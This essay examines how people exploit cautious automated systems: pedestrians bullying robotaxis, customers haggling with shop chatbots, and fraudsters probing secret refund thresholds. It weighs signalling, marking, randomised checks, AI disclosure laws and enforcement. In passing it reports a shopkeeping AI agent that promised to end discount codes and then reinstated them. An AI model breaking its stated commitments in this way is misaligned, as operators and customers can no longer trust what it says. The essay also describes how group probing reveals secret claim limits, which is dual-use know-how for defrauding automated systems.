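Under Sequential Chicken, a car must occasionally keep driving towards a person it has seen and could avoid, which many people would find unacceptable. If one such contest in a million led to a crash, and each of Waymo's half a million weekly trips included one contest, the fleet would hit someone about every two weeks to save about a second per trip.

One defence of assertive cars is that all driving trades risk for time. A city that lets cars drive at 30 km/h instead of 20 accepts more deaths so that people can travel faster. But a car at 30 km/h still brakes for anyone it sees, whereas a car playing Sequential Chicken sometimes holds back from braking for a particular person because that person hasn't given way.

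A car that doesn't yield would also endanger people whom the threat can't deter. A small child, a drunk person or a blind person may not notice that the car won't yield. The car would need to recognise these people reliably and yield to them every time. If it could, some adults would learn to imitate them.

Pretending to be dangerous doesn't work for long either. If a car drove towards people and always braked at the last moment, a few videos would be enough to show people that it always stops.

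Designers can, however, replace the danger with something unpleasant that the car can safely do every time. Camara and Fox proposed invading people's personal space, which people dislike. A very small penalty in every contest can deter people as much as a terrible one that they hardly ever face. A pedestrian with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million seconds loses one second on average, which is equivalent to a moment of discomfort that they would wait one second to avoid.

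The 3 seconds from the trial would not deter the pedestrian in the earlier example, who gains 6.5 seconds on average by stepping out in front of a robotaxi. A full-sized car would probably make people more uncomfortable than a small vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second, but nobody has measured by how much.

A car can safely come close to people only at very low speeds. At walking pace, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes firmly stops in about half a metre, so it can creep to within a metre of someone and still stop in time. At 30 km/h the same car needs nearly nine metres, so it could not invade someone's personal space without putting them in real danger.

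A car can use noise as a penalty at any speed, and can include a message explaining the reason. But noise also disturbs everyone nearby, and drivers may soon ignore a fleet that honks at every minor offence. Delay is the gentlest penalty. A car can impose some delay by moving out of the way slowly, but this delays its passenger just as much. None of these penalties would deter someone who blocks a robotaxi to frighten its passenger, since that person wants the delay and may enjoy the noise.

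Any penalty a car uses should depend on who had the right of way. Cooper's car punished only players who had taken its turn. Sequential Chicken has no such rule, because its players care only about distance and time. In an extension that Soni and Fox describe, a stronger party, such as a car facing a pedestrian, yields less and wins more often. On a marked crosswalk, where the pedestrian normally has priority, a car playing this game would be bullying the pedestrian.

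## How much a system should reveal about its next move

A penalty deters people only if they understand it, and players on the bridge who heard no horn did not understand it. But people who know how a car behaves can also use that knowledge to push in front of it. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of a car's behavior to reveal.

### Legible and predictable movement

People near a machine infer its goal from its movement, as when a pedestrian sees a car slow down and concludes that it is going to stop. If they already know the goal, they predict the movement, as when a cyclist who knows that a car is turning right expects it to cross the cycle lane. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) expresses both inferences mathematically. It calls movement *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and *predictable*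 if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from the cost, C[ξ], that an observer attaches to a path ξ, such as its length. People expect a machine to move efficiently, so the cheapest path is the most predictable:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

For legibility, imagine an observer who has watched the machine move from its start, S, to a point Q, and wonders which goal, G, it is heading for. Let V_G(S) be the cost of the cheapest path from S to G, and V_G(Q) the cost of the cheapest path from Q. Then:

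P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(C[path so far] + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)))

P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed before the machine moved. The sum in the inner brackets is the detour, the extra cost the machine has incurred so far if its goal is G. A bigger detour makes G less likely. A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early moments.

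Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, and an observer at first thinks either is equally likely to be the target. If the arm goes straight to the right bottle, it wastes nothing, but by some early point it would have wasted 1 unit if the left bottle were the target, so the observer gives the right bottle a 73% chance. If the arm swings out to the right instead, it wastes half a unit in reaching for the right bottle but would have wasted 2.5 units in reaching for the left, and the chance rises to 88%. The swing is more legible but less predictable, because someone who knew the goal would have expected a straight line.

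Dragan and Srinivasa had 432 people online watch a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. People recognised the goal sooner when the reach was exaggerated, but rated the direct reach closer to what they had expected, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and the second didn't hold for HERB. Five more people, asked how HERB would move, gave five different answers. A company that wants a driverless car to be predictable has the same difficulty, because people disagree about what the car ought to do.

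Exaggeration also stops helping at some point. If a machine strays too far from the expected path, people begin to think it is broken or doing something else entirely, so the researchers cap C[ξ].

Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design, told Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* that the company's cars may nudge forward at an intersection to show that they are about to take their turn. A passenger in the same story was puzzled when his Waymo signalled left and then didn't turn. That mistake could matter much more to a driver waiting to pull out.

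### The same signals help someone who wants to push in

A legible car shows people what it is doing now. Its signals often also reveal what it would do if someone stepped out in front of it, which is what a person needs to know to exploit it.

Suppose a car fails to stop for 1 in 50,000 people who step out, and four in five of these failures happen because it hasn't detected the person. With the earlier values (a wait of 10 seconds, and a collision as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds), the risk of stepping out is equivalent to losing 20 seconds, which is longer than the wait, so an impatient pedestrian waits. If the car has a light that comes on when it detects someone, a pedestrian who sees the light faces a risk of only about 1 in 250,000, equivalent to losing 4 seconds, and steps out.

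A light that signals a car's next move helps nervous pedestrians at a marked crosswalk, who no longer have to guess what the car will do. But the company can't hide the light from impatient pedestrians who would exploit it.

### When it pays to be known

Letting people know a system's policy harms its owner only if the policy is to give in to pressure. Suppose a shop's chatbot is selling an item for £100. The item cost the shop £70 and is worth £110 to the customer. The customer can pay, or can spend £3 worth of time asking for a £15 discount. If the bot refuses, the customer gets annoyed and buys the item from a rival for £102. This table lists the customer's gain first and the shop's second, both in pounds.

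| | Chatbot gives in | Chatbot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer asks for a discount** | 22, 15 | 5, 0 |
| **Customer pays full price** | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |

Once the customer has asked, giving in earns the shop £15 and refusing earns it nothing. A bot that tries to earn the most it can in each conversation therefore gives in. Customers who know this ask every time, and the shop earns £15 instead of £30.

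Now suppose the shop fixes the price in a program that the bot can't override. A customer who knows this gains £10 by paying and only £5 by asking, so the customer pays and the shop earns £30. If the customer wrongly expects the bot to give in, they ask, and the shop loses the sale. The shop should therefore advertise that its bot won't give in, whereas a shop whose bot does give in is worse off if customers find out.

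The shop with the firm bot is the leader in a Stackelberg game, like the punishing car on the bridge. Being able to commit openly generally can't hurt a leader, because the leader could always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, and the other side would have no reason to respond differently. Often the leader can do better than in that equilibrium, as the shop does here.

But the commitment works only if customers believe it. In this example they pay only if they think the bot refuses more than about 71% of the time, and a few screenshots of successful haggling could push their estimate below that. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent promised to end its discount codes but soon brought them back, which gave its customers little reason to believe an announcement.

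A robotaxi company can't commit to holding its course in a game of chicken, but it can commit to measures that injure nobody, such as keeping the doors locked for as long as someone blocks the car, and it gains if would-be robbers know this. But the public already knows that the car will yield at a crossing, which is the rule that matters most there.

### Should driverless cars be marked?

One way to hide a car's yielding policy is to leave the car unmarked. In 2016 Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on London's main roads by 2018, all looking like ordinary Volvos, according to Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*. Volvo engineer Erik Coelingh expected people to challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* quotes him from the Observer as saying,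 "Just to be on the safe side they will all be unmarked cars."

The Dutch and Chinese experiments with recognisable cars suggest that he was right to expect a difference. But leaving a car unmarked hides it only if it also drives like a person, because drivers on the Texas test track reacted to smoother driving without knowing what they were following.

Since then, regulators and standards bodies have moved towards marking vehicles that are driving themselves. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) examines 620 publications on how driverless vehicles communicate with people outside, along with company and regulatory documents. Singapore's 2024 rules require autonomous vehicles to display distinctive lights in automated mode. China drafted a standard for such lights in 2023, and the engineering body SAE issued a recommended practice in 2019.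 Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lights.

If a light shows when a car is driving itself, pedestrians know not to rely on eye contact with the person behind the wheel, and a police officer could see why that person is reading. But on a private car that only sometimes drives itself, the light also shows everyone when the car is most cautious. With the earlier figures, if one car in ten drives itself and nobody can tell which, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a random car loses about 45 seconds on average, so people wait for all of them. Once lights identify the self-driving car, people can step out in front of that one alone. Its owner may then start switching the automation off in town.

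Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Of the publications Tran and colleagues reviewed, only 28 compared manual and automated operation, and only ten concerned places where driverless vehicles were already running.

### What a car should display

Many designers want to go beyond a marker and have the car signal to people. Carmakers have proposed road projections, smiling grilles and headlamps that look like eyes. One Audi concept would use a laser to spell out "Stop!" to pedestrians.

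Tran and colleagues found broad agreement that a vehicle's displays to pedestrians should describe what the vehicle is doing and leave the decision to cross to the pedestrian, so "Stopping" is better than "Cross now". Participants in some experiments preferred instructions. But other people may see an instruction meant for one pedestrian, and the car can't guarantee that the driver in the next lane will stop.

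Researchers disagree about whether cars need displays. People already judge cars mostly by how they move, and critics worry that pedestrians will rely on displays too much or look at the wrong thing. Supporters say a display can replace eye contact and correct pedestrians' misreadings of the car's movement. Studies in virtual reality tend to favour displays, but trials with physical prototypes have had more mixed results, which should count against the stronger claims for displays.

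Companies have mostly kept their cars' signals simple. Waymo's roof dome first showed identifiers in 2020 to help passengers find their car, and by 2023 it could also show that a pedestrian was crossing or warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Baidu and Pony.ai appear to rely mainly on the car's movement to show what it will do next. Vehicle lighting rules also limit what cars can display, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in projections onto the road.

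Exploitation has had little attention in this research. Only 14 of the publications covered malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and other negative effects. Signals that confirm detection, like the light in the example above, are the most likely to encourage people to push in, because they remove the doubt that keeps people on the kerb.

A display can't easily create a threat either. A car could show "Going" as it enters a crossing, but if it brakes whenever someone steps out, people who cross there often will learn to ignore the word. General Motors has patented a response to hostile pedestrians that could escalate from lights and sounds to driving away by another route or notifying the authorities. The last two steps don't depend on pedestrians believing a display.

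### Saying that a bot is a bot

A phone or chat system can pass as human much more easily than a robotaxi can. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured the loss in efficiency when people are told that they are dealing with a bot. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some against another person and the rest against a bot. They told about half the participants truthfully which kind of partner they had and misled the others.

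The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a human, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time while the bot kept its partners cooperating. But believing that their partner was a bot lowered people's cooperation by about ten percentage points. The bot elicited more cooperation than a real human when people thought it was human, but less for most of the game when they were told it was a bot.

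The penalty was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second and third, when people had seen their partner's earlier moves and still gave a supposed bot less credit for cooperating. They didn't profit from this. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, since the bot retaliated against people who kept defecting.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that the data showed they would do better if they treated the bot as human. This made no difference. But in the British experiment with GPT-5.2, players who could talk to their partner before every round cooperated slightly more with the AI than with a person. Players in the 2019 study could not chat with a partner that talks like a modern chatbot, so the ten points may not apply to such chatbots.

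The researchers raised the possibility that people might agree in advance to let machines deceive them, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. A company can't ask for permission in each conversation, because asking would reveal the deception.

Lawmakers have mostly gone the other way. In the European Union, the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, fill in the details:

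- A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is an ambiguous label such as "assistant".
- The system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks.
- One clear notice at the start will usually do, but riskier settings, including complaints handling, will probably need reminders.
- An AI agent that negotiates or buys things must also disclose whom it is acting for.

The last point could help shops, since a refund claim may now come from a customer's own AI assistant.

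A California law signed in September 2026 forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as a human. They must also disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January. Twelve states also have laws on companion chatbots, which commonly require disclosure, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026).

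The California law also affects bargaining. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or book an appointment within one business day. If employees then grant discounts that the bot refused, customers will learn to get around the bot by asking for a person, so the company has to hold its staff to the same discount limit.

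Neither Article 50's duty to disclose an AI nor the California law requires a company to publish what its bot may concede.

### Keeping the rule vague

Companies can admit that they use a machine and still be vague about how it decides. Economists have studied this kind of vagueness mostly in pay schemes. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks. Only the worker knows which one is easier. If the pay scheme is transparent, the worker leans towards the easy task. If the employer leaves it unclear which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk puts effort into both.

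The refund reviewers on Chinese platforms, whose bonuses rewarded only speed, would be a natural case for a vague bonus scheme. A platform could announce that next month's bonus will depend on either speed or accuracy, without saying which. This exposes reviewers to more risk, so they may want higher pay, but Ederer and colleagues identify circumstances in which the vague scheme is still better overall.

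Keeping people uncertain about a system's next move works less well with customers than with workers, because it relies on people having something to lose. A worker who guesses wrong loses part of a bonus, but a customer whose false refund claim is refused is no worse off, so uncertainty gives them no reason to hold back. Meanwhile, honest customers can't tell what evidence to keep.

Whether a company should publish its rule depends on the easiest way to satisfy it. If a shop gives a refund once the courier has scanned the parcel and the warehouse has opened it, the easiest way to get one is to send the goods back, so the shop loses nothing by announcing the rule. If it gives a refund for any photograph that shows a crack, announcing the rule encourages people to submit AI-generated photos.

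### Secret thresholds and random ones

Suppose a platform pays claims without checking them up to a secret limit between $1 and $128. Someone who claims $65 learns which half of the range the limit is in by seeing whether the claim is checked. A second claim narrows the limit to a quarter of the range, and a seventh gives the exact amount. Seven people who share their results in a group chat need only one claim each, so none looks suspicious.

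A platform can change its claim limit often, or set a different one for each account, to slow down people who exploit the limit. It still has to deal with honest customers who ask why it refused their claims. China's Order 116 requires platforms to explain measures they take against a customer, and a truthful explanation such as "claims above $40 need a video" immediately reveals the limit.

Random rules stay effective longer, because people can know the whole rule and still not know what will happen to them. If a program approves claims up to a fixed limit of $40, a liar who knows the rule claims $40 and always gets it. If the program instead draws a new limit for each order, with all amounts between $20 and $60 equally likely, a claim of $*x* in that range succeeds with probability (60 − *x*)/40. The liar does best by claiming $30, which succeeds three times in four and brings in $22.50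 on average. The random limit cuts the liar's takings by almost half, although the average limit is still $40.

The program must draw only once for each order and keep the result. Otherwise, a refused customer can resubmit the same claim until it succeeds, as they can with many chatbots.

The randomness inconveniences some honest customers. Two people with the same $30 broken lamp can get different treatment, because the program pays three in four at once and asks the fourth for more evidence. One defence is that both had the same chance of being asked, like travellers when an airport picks people at random for a search. A person with a genuine claim may reply that their lamp was just as broken as everyone else's. I expect most people would accept a lottery over who must send a video, but far fewer would accept one over who gets their money back.

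Unlike a lottery, a secret rule can single people out, and it may stay in place for a long time because its victims can't see it. Marking all of Hengshan county as high-risk, for example, would have been much harder to defend as a published rule.

A car can't use randomness in this way, for the same reasons that count against Sequential Chicken.

### What to reveal and what to hold back

A useful test for whether to reveal something is whether an honest person would use the information. Honest people need to know that they are dealing with a machine, so they can decide how far to trust it, and what it is about to do, so they can keep out of its way. Knowing any firm limits spares them pointless arguments. The system should also reveal the existence of random checks and the penalty for lying because, as with the audit rate for refunds, a check deters only people who expect it.

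The exact amount below which a shop stops checking claims is useful only to someone deciding how much to lie about. An honest customer with a broken $30 lamp will claim $30 whatever the limit is. Knowing which orders the program has picked for checking is likewise useful only to someone planning a false claim. A company can keep both secret without withholding anything honest customers need.

This division is less clear for cars, because "I am stopping for you" is both an immediate intention and an invitation. Most designers would accept some extra pushing in to keep pedestrians from misreading a car. I think they are right, but nobody has measured how much there would be.

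Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not rule out machines that pass as human with the public's general consent. The new laws mostly prevent companies from doing this, but they don't settle whether it would be wrong. It also isn't clear who should check a secret threshold. A company could show it to a regulator or an outside auditor, who could look for rules that punish a whole county, but each additional person who knows the number could leak it.

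## Laws, enforcement and social norms against exploitation

A shop can keep its refund threshold secret, but nearly everyone knows that a robotaxi stops for people. If the car also can't threaten anyone, deterrence has to come from police, courts, street design or other people on the pavement. Courts have already jailed people for false refund claims, and a tribunal has made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. The law on obstructing driverless cars is much less developed.

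Andrew Miller describes four ways a city could respond in Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*:

- **Acceptance.** The city lets people take priority from robotaxis, and perhaps calls this reclaiming the streets.
- **Authority.** The cars' sensors record offenders, software identifies them by number plate or face, and fines follow automatically.
- **Separation.** Robotaxis get their own lanes behind kerbs, bollards or fences.
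- **Culture.** People come to see pushing in front of a robotaxi as rude, like jumping a queue.

Miller favours culture. He likes some things about authority but thinks no Western city would ever dare to try it.

### Acceptance

Miller expects small delays to compound. Once pedestrians learn that they can cross anywhere, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis. Buses, freight and ambulances will then get stuck in the same queues.

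He offers no measurements for this, and his opening scene, in which a man crosses a Phoenix junction against the signal, is hypothetical. The slowdowns that researchers have measured are small. For example, a Waymo typically lost 2.4 km/h when a driver cut in.

Miller also expects people in a hurry to give up on robotaxis, which would limit the damage. Companies would then run fewer cars, leaving fewer to exploit. A city that accepts exploitation may therefore end up with robotaxis on quiet streets and human drivers everywhere else, as in Millard-Ball's third scenario. That would avoid gridlock but would be bad for people who can't drive.

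### What prosecutors can charge now

No American law from 2025 or 2026 seems to make interfering with a driverless car an offence in itself. Prosecutors rely on general laws and have mostly charged vandalism, which requires damage.

In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly stabbing the tyres of Waymos over three days. According to KQED, police arrested the defendant on the third day, released them two days later, and arrested them again on 3 July after linking them to more of the attacks. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and a judge kept them in custody as a possible risk to the public.

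A second San Francisco case is closer to exploitation. On 4 July 2025 a man allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone over its sensors, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). He allegedly damaged two more Waymos that month and, in August, stamped on the windscreen of a fourth until it caved in, with a passenger inside. He faced four counts of vandalism, presumably one for each incident, including the one with the cone. Prosecutors also alleged that he was already on release in other cases, including one over damage to a Waymo. If so, a pending prosecution had not deterred him.

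Harassing an autonomous car may not lead to charges if the car isn't damaged. Police in Denver have photos and video of a man who has been egging Waymos, and they traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers. But a spokesperson for the district attorney said the office didn't believe a crime had been committed "because there was no damage," Stumpf reports. Waymo disagrees, since it has to take each car out of service and pay for the cleaning. Officials are still investigating.

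Vandalism law therefore doesn't cover most exploitation, which leaves the machine in working order. Obstruction laws fit better. Arizona, Texas and Colorado all have general offences of obstructing a street, none of which requires damage. The Denver spokesperson didn't say in the statement whether blocking the cars with a Toyota and cones was such an offence.

California's closest equivalent, section 647c of its Penal Code, makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully and maliciously obstruct the free movement of "any person" on a street. That clearly covers a passenger whose robotaxi can't leave because a man is standing in front of it. An empty robotaxi has no person inside to obstruct, though the drivers stuck behind it might count. Men who trap passengers commit the more serious wrong and can already be charged, but they have usually left by the time the police arrive.

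### Waymo's civil suits

A company can also sue without having to prove a crime. Waymo did so twice in 2024, seeking about $271,000 in all, according to The Independent. One suit accused the defendant in the tyre case of damaging 19 cars. Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages* reports that Waymo wanted $21,898.76 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages. The compensation comes to about $1,150 a car.

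The other suit was against a Tesla driver over a crash with an empty Waymo. A post from an account that seemed to belong to the driver blamed the Waymo for braking suddenly. If that were true, the crash would have resulted from the Waymo's caution rather than from an attack on it.

News outlets covered these filings, but there seem to be no reports of how either suit or either San Francisco prosecution ended, so other people are unlikely to know what penalties, if any, followed. A large award against a person with little money would also be hard to collect.

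### Jaywalking is becoming legal

Pedestrians who take priority from robotaxis face even less risk of punishment because several states and cities have relaxed their jaywalking rules. Miller lists four of these places, but he dates some of the changes by the vote and others by when they took effect.

| Place | Change | Decided | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Police can't stop someone only for jaywalking | 2020 | 2021 |
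| California | Police can stop a pedestrian only if there is immediate danger of a collision | 2022 | 2023 |
| Denver | The council decriminalised jaywalking | 2023 | 2023 |
| New York City | People may cross anywhere, but have no priority outside crosswalks | 2024 | 2025 |

Kansas City, Missouri, and the state of Nevada also relaxed their rules in 2021. Miller says the main motive for these reforms, none of which was about driverless cars, was to take away a power that police were abusing.

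California's Vehicle Code still prohibits pedestrians from unnecessarily delaying traffic in a crosswalk, which describes the exploitation of robotaxis quite well. But the police can't stop anyone for it unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. The more reliably a car brakes, the less danger there is, so the law protects pedestrians most from police stops when they step in front of the most cautious cars. A court might still find that walking in front of any moving car is dangerous, but an officer who has repeatedly seen Waymos stop for pedestrians would have trouble arguing that.

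Fines could deter impatient pedestrians without much enforcement. In the earlier example, stepping out in front of a robotaxi saves 6.5 seconds on average, which is worth about 5 cents to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. A $100 fine would cancel that gain if police issued it for one such crossing in 1,800. This would take much less enforcement than the automatic citations Miller imagines, though people may ignore a risk that small. Police would also have to tell exploiters from people who had priority or thought the car was further away, and the old jaywalking laws gave them this same kind of discretion.

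### Cameras as witnesses

Robotaxis record the people who interfere with them. In the 2024 tyre case, the cars' cameras captured all 17 incidents in the charges. A human taxi driver who found a flat tyre in the morning would probably have had no footage to show the police.

Cameras don't always lead to an arrest, though. *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* (Hughes, 2026) describes a thief in San Francisco who took a robotaxi with 29 cameras to and from a burglary. Police still hadn't arrested anyone when the story appeared in June. Cameras also don't deter everyone who knows they are there. In July, authorities in the Bay Area detained two teenagers who had allegedly fired projectiles from a Waymo they were riding in (CBS News, *Bay Area teen Waymo riders nabbed for allegedly shooting projectiles from robotaxi*, 2026).

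Identifying pedestrians from video would require facial recognition. Miller doubts that the software is good enough, and doubts even more that the public would accept it. To find one person who blocked a car, a system would have to scan the faces of thousands who only walked past.

Some people already object to the recording itself. The San Francisco group behind the cone campaign called robotaxis "a surveillance nightmare", according to *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024). In June 2025, people protesting immigration raids in Los Angeles set several Waymos on fire, and 404 Media (2025) mentioned the cars' video cameras in its report. Time (2025) cites another explanation from the Wall Street Journal, that the vandals partly wanted to obstruct traffic, a long-standing protest tactic. If the cameras partly motivate some attacks, a company that gives the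 police more footage could provoke more of them.

As a reasonable compromise, a company can save the footage when someone blocks or damages a car and delete the rest quickly, and police can get a warrant for anything else. Prosecutors could still have brought charges in the tyre case under this rule. The rule would do nothing about the pedestrian with the iced coffee, but a delay of a few seconds doesn't justify tracking people's faces.

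### Separate lanes

Miller would put robotaxis on reserved main roads, where pedestrians cross only at set points, and let people and slow-moving cars mix freely on the streets between them. He says Barcelona is building a network of this kind. Designers of a new town could plan for it from the start, but he thinks converting existing cities would take far too long.

Keeping pedestrians off the road protects a robotaxi from people stepping out, but the car still has to handle every other unfamiliar situation. American freeways already exclude pedestrians, and Waymo has had to take its cars off them because they drove into closed lanes. Passengers also have to get out somewhere, usually on an ordinary street where anyone can stand in front of the car.

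### How jaywalking became an offence

Car interests in the United States changed the norms of the street about a century ago, as the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early twentieth century, people walked and children played in the street, and when a car hit someone, the public and the courts usually blamed the driver.

In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a rule that would have mechanically limited cars to 25 mph. Local car dealers campaigned against it, and it lost. Car clubs, dealers and manufacturers then worked harder to shift the blame to pedestrians. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant person from the country. In some cities, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had crossed improperly.

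Los Angeles adopted a strict traffic code in 1925, with industry support. Police enforced it partly by embarrassing offenders, blowing a whistle so that everyone on the street would look at them. A 1928 national model ordinance drew on the Los Angeles code, and many cities copied the ordinance.

So who has priority on the street is partly a political choice, and a well-funded industry has changed it before. Robotaxi companies could try something similar, which would lead to the fences and fines in Millard-Ball's second scenario. But pedestrians in the 1920s had a strong reason to obey the new rules, because cars were killing thousands of them every year. If cars are certain to stop, pedestrians don't have that reason, and a campaign to make them wait would have to rely on embarrassment alone.

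Embarrassment may be enough to deter the mildest kind of exploitation, such as when a pedestrian gains only 6.5 seconds, if someone gives the pedestrian a disapproving look.

### Do bystanders step in?

Miller compares the change he wants to the one that made smoking in restaurants unacceptable. He thinks people in San Francisco already police one another, and he would help them by having the car sound a loud alarm or having a remote worker tell the offender over a loudspeaker to step away.

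His evidence is one Inside Edition video, which he admits the programme made to frighten viewers. There are a few other cases, and they point in both directions:

- In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations. Mollman describes a video in which people cheer as someone starts to break its windows with a skateboard. Others then set it on fire.
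- In January 2026 bystanders cheered on the man who attacked Doug Fulop's Waymo.
- In July 2026 a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood in the middle of the day, and police arrested a suspect, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

Filming is a kind of restraint, but people also film things because they are entertaining. Nobody seems to have counted how often bystanders object, join in or walk past. Dramatic attacks are more likely to reach the news than a passer-by saying "come on, let it go", so these cases probably understate ordinary disapproval.

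An alarm draws bystanders' attention, which helps only if they side with the car. In Chinatown, the crowd was already watching. Bystanders may also object less to bullying when the car is automated, as people did in the video study. Someone who blocks a robotaxi often seems to bother only a company, whereas smoking bothered everyone else in the room.

Miller responds by talking about the passenger, who may be a nurse on the way to a shift or an elderly person who can no longer drive. This is probably the companies' best argument, and it is often true. It can't work when the car is empty, and people may not be able to tell whether anyone is inside through a Waymo's dark windows.

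### Who should adapt

Recent laws in California put the burden on operators. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices to driverless-car companies for moving violations (Fox LA, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). SB 1246, which covers remote staffing and technicians, became law on 30 September (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Under an earlier version of the bill, violations were not crimes, and city or county lawyers would bring cases in civil court, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

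In July Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the Bay Area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)).

The case for making operators adapt is that they chose to put the cars on the street and they earn the fares, so residents, who didn't choose this, shouldn't have to change their behavior for a company's benefit. Dave Cortese, the state senator behind SB 1246, said that companies can't "leave first responders to figure out the consequences" (Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). An operator can also hire more staff next month, while public habits may take decades to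 change.

Passengers are members of the public too, but an operator can't protect them from someone blocking the car without endangering that person. Nobody would fine a taxi firm because a stranger stood in front of one of its cabs. The Reason Foundation makes a narrower objection in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). It shares the goal of safe operation but says the bill adds rigid instructions where regulators should set performance standards. Such a standard could limit how long a car may block a road, rather than fix the number of staff per car.

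The right response depends on what people are doing. Someone who crosses in front of a robotaxi is using the street much as pedestrians did before the 1920s, and it makes more sense for the company to plan for the delay than for police to pursue people over a few seconds. Trapping a passenger, however, is wrong whoever is driving, and the police should treat it as they would if the victim were in an ordinary taxi.

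Fines on operators also give people a new way to exploit the cars' caution. Someone who wants to hurt Waymo could put a traffic cone on one of its cars near a fire, and the company might be fined unless the courts excuse stops that someone else caused. The 30-minute allowance makes this harder, since the cone campaigners found that a crew could arrive within ten minutes. A shorter deadline would get fire engines through sooner, but it would also make this tactic easier.
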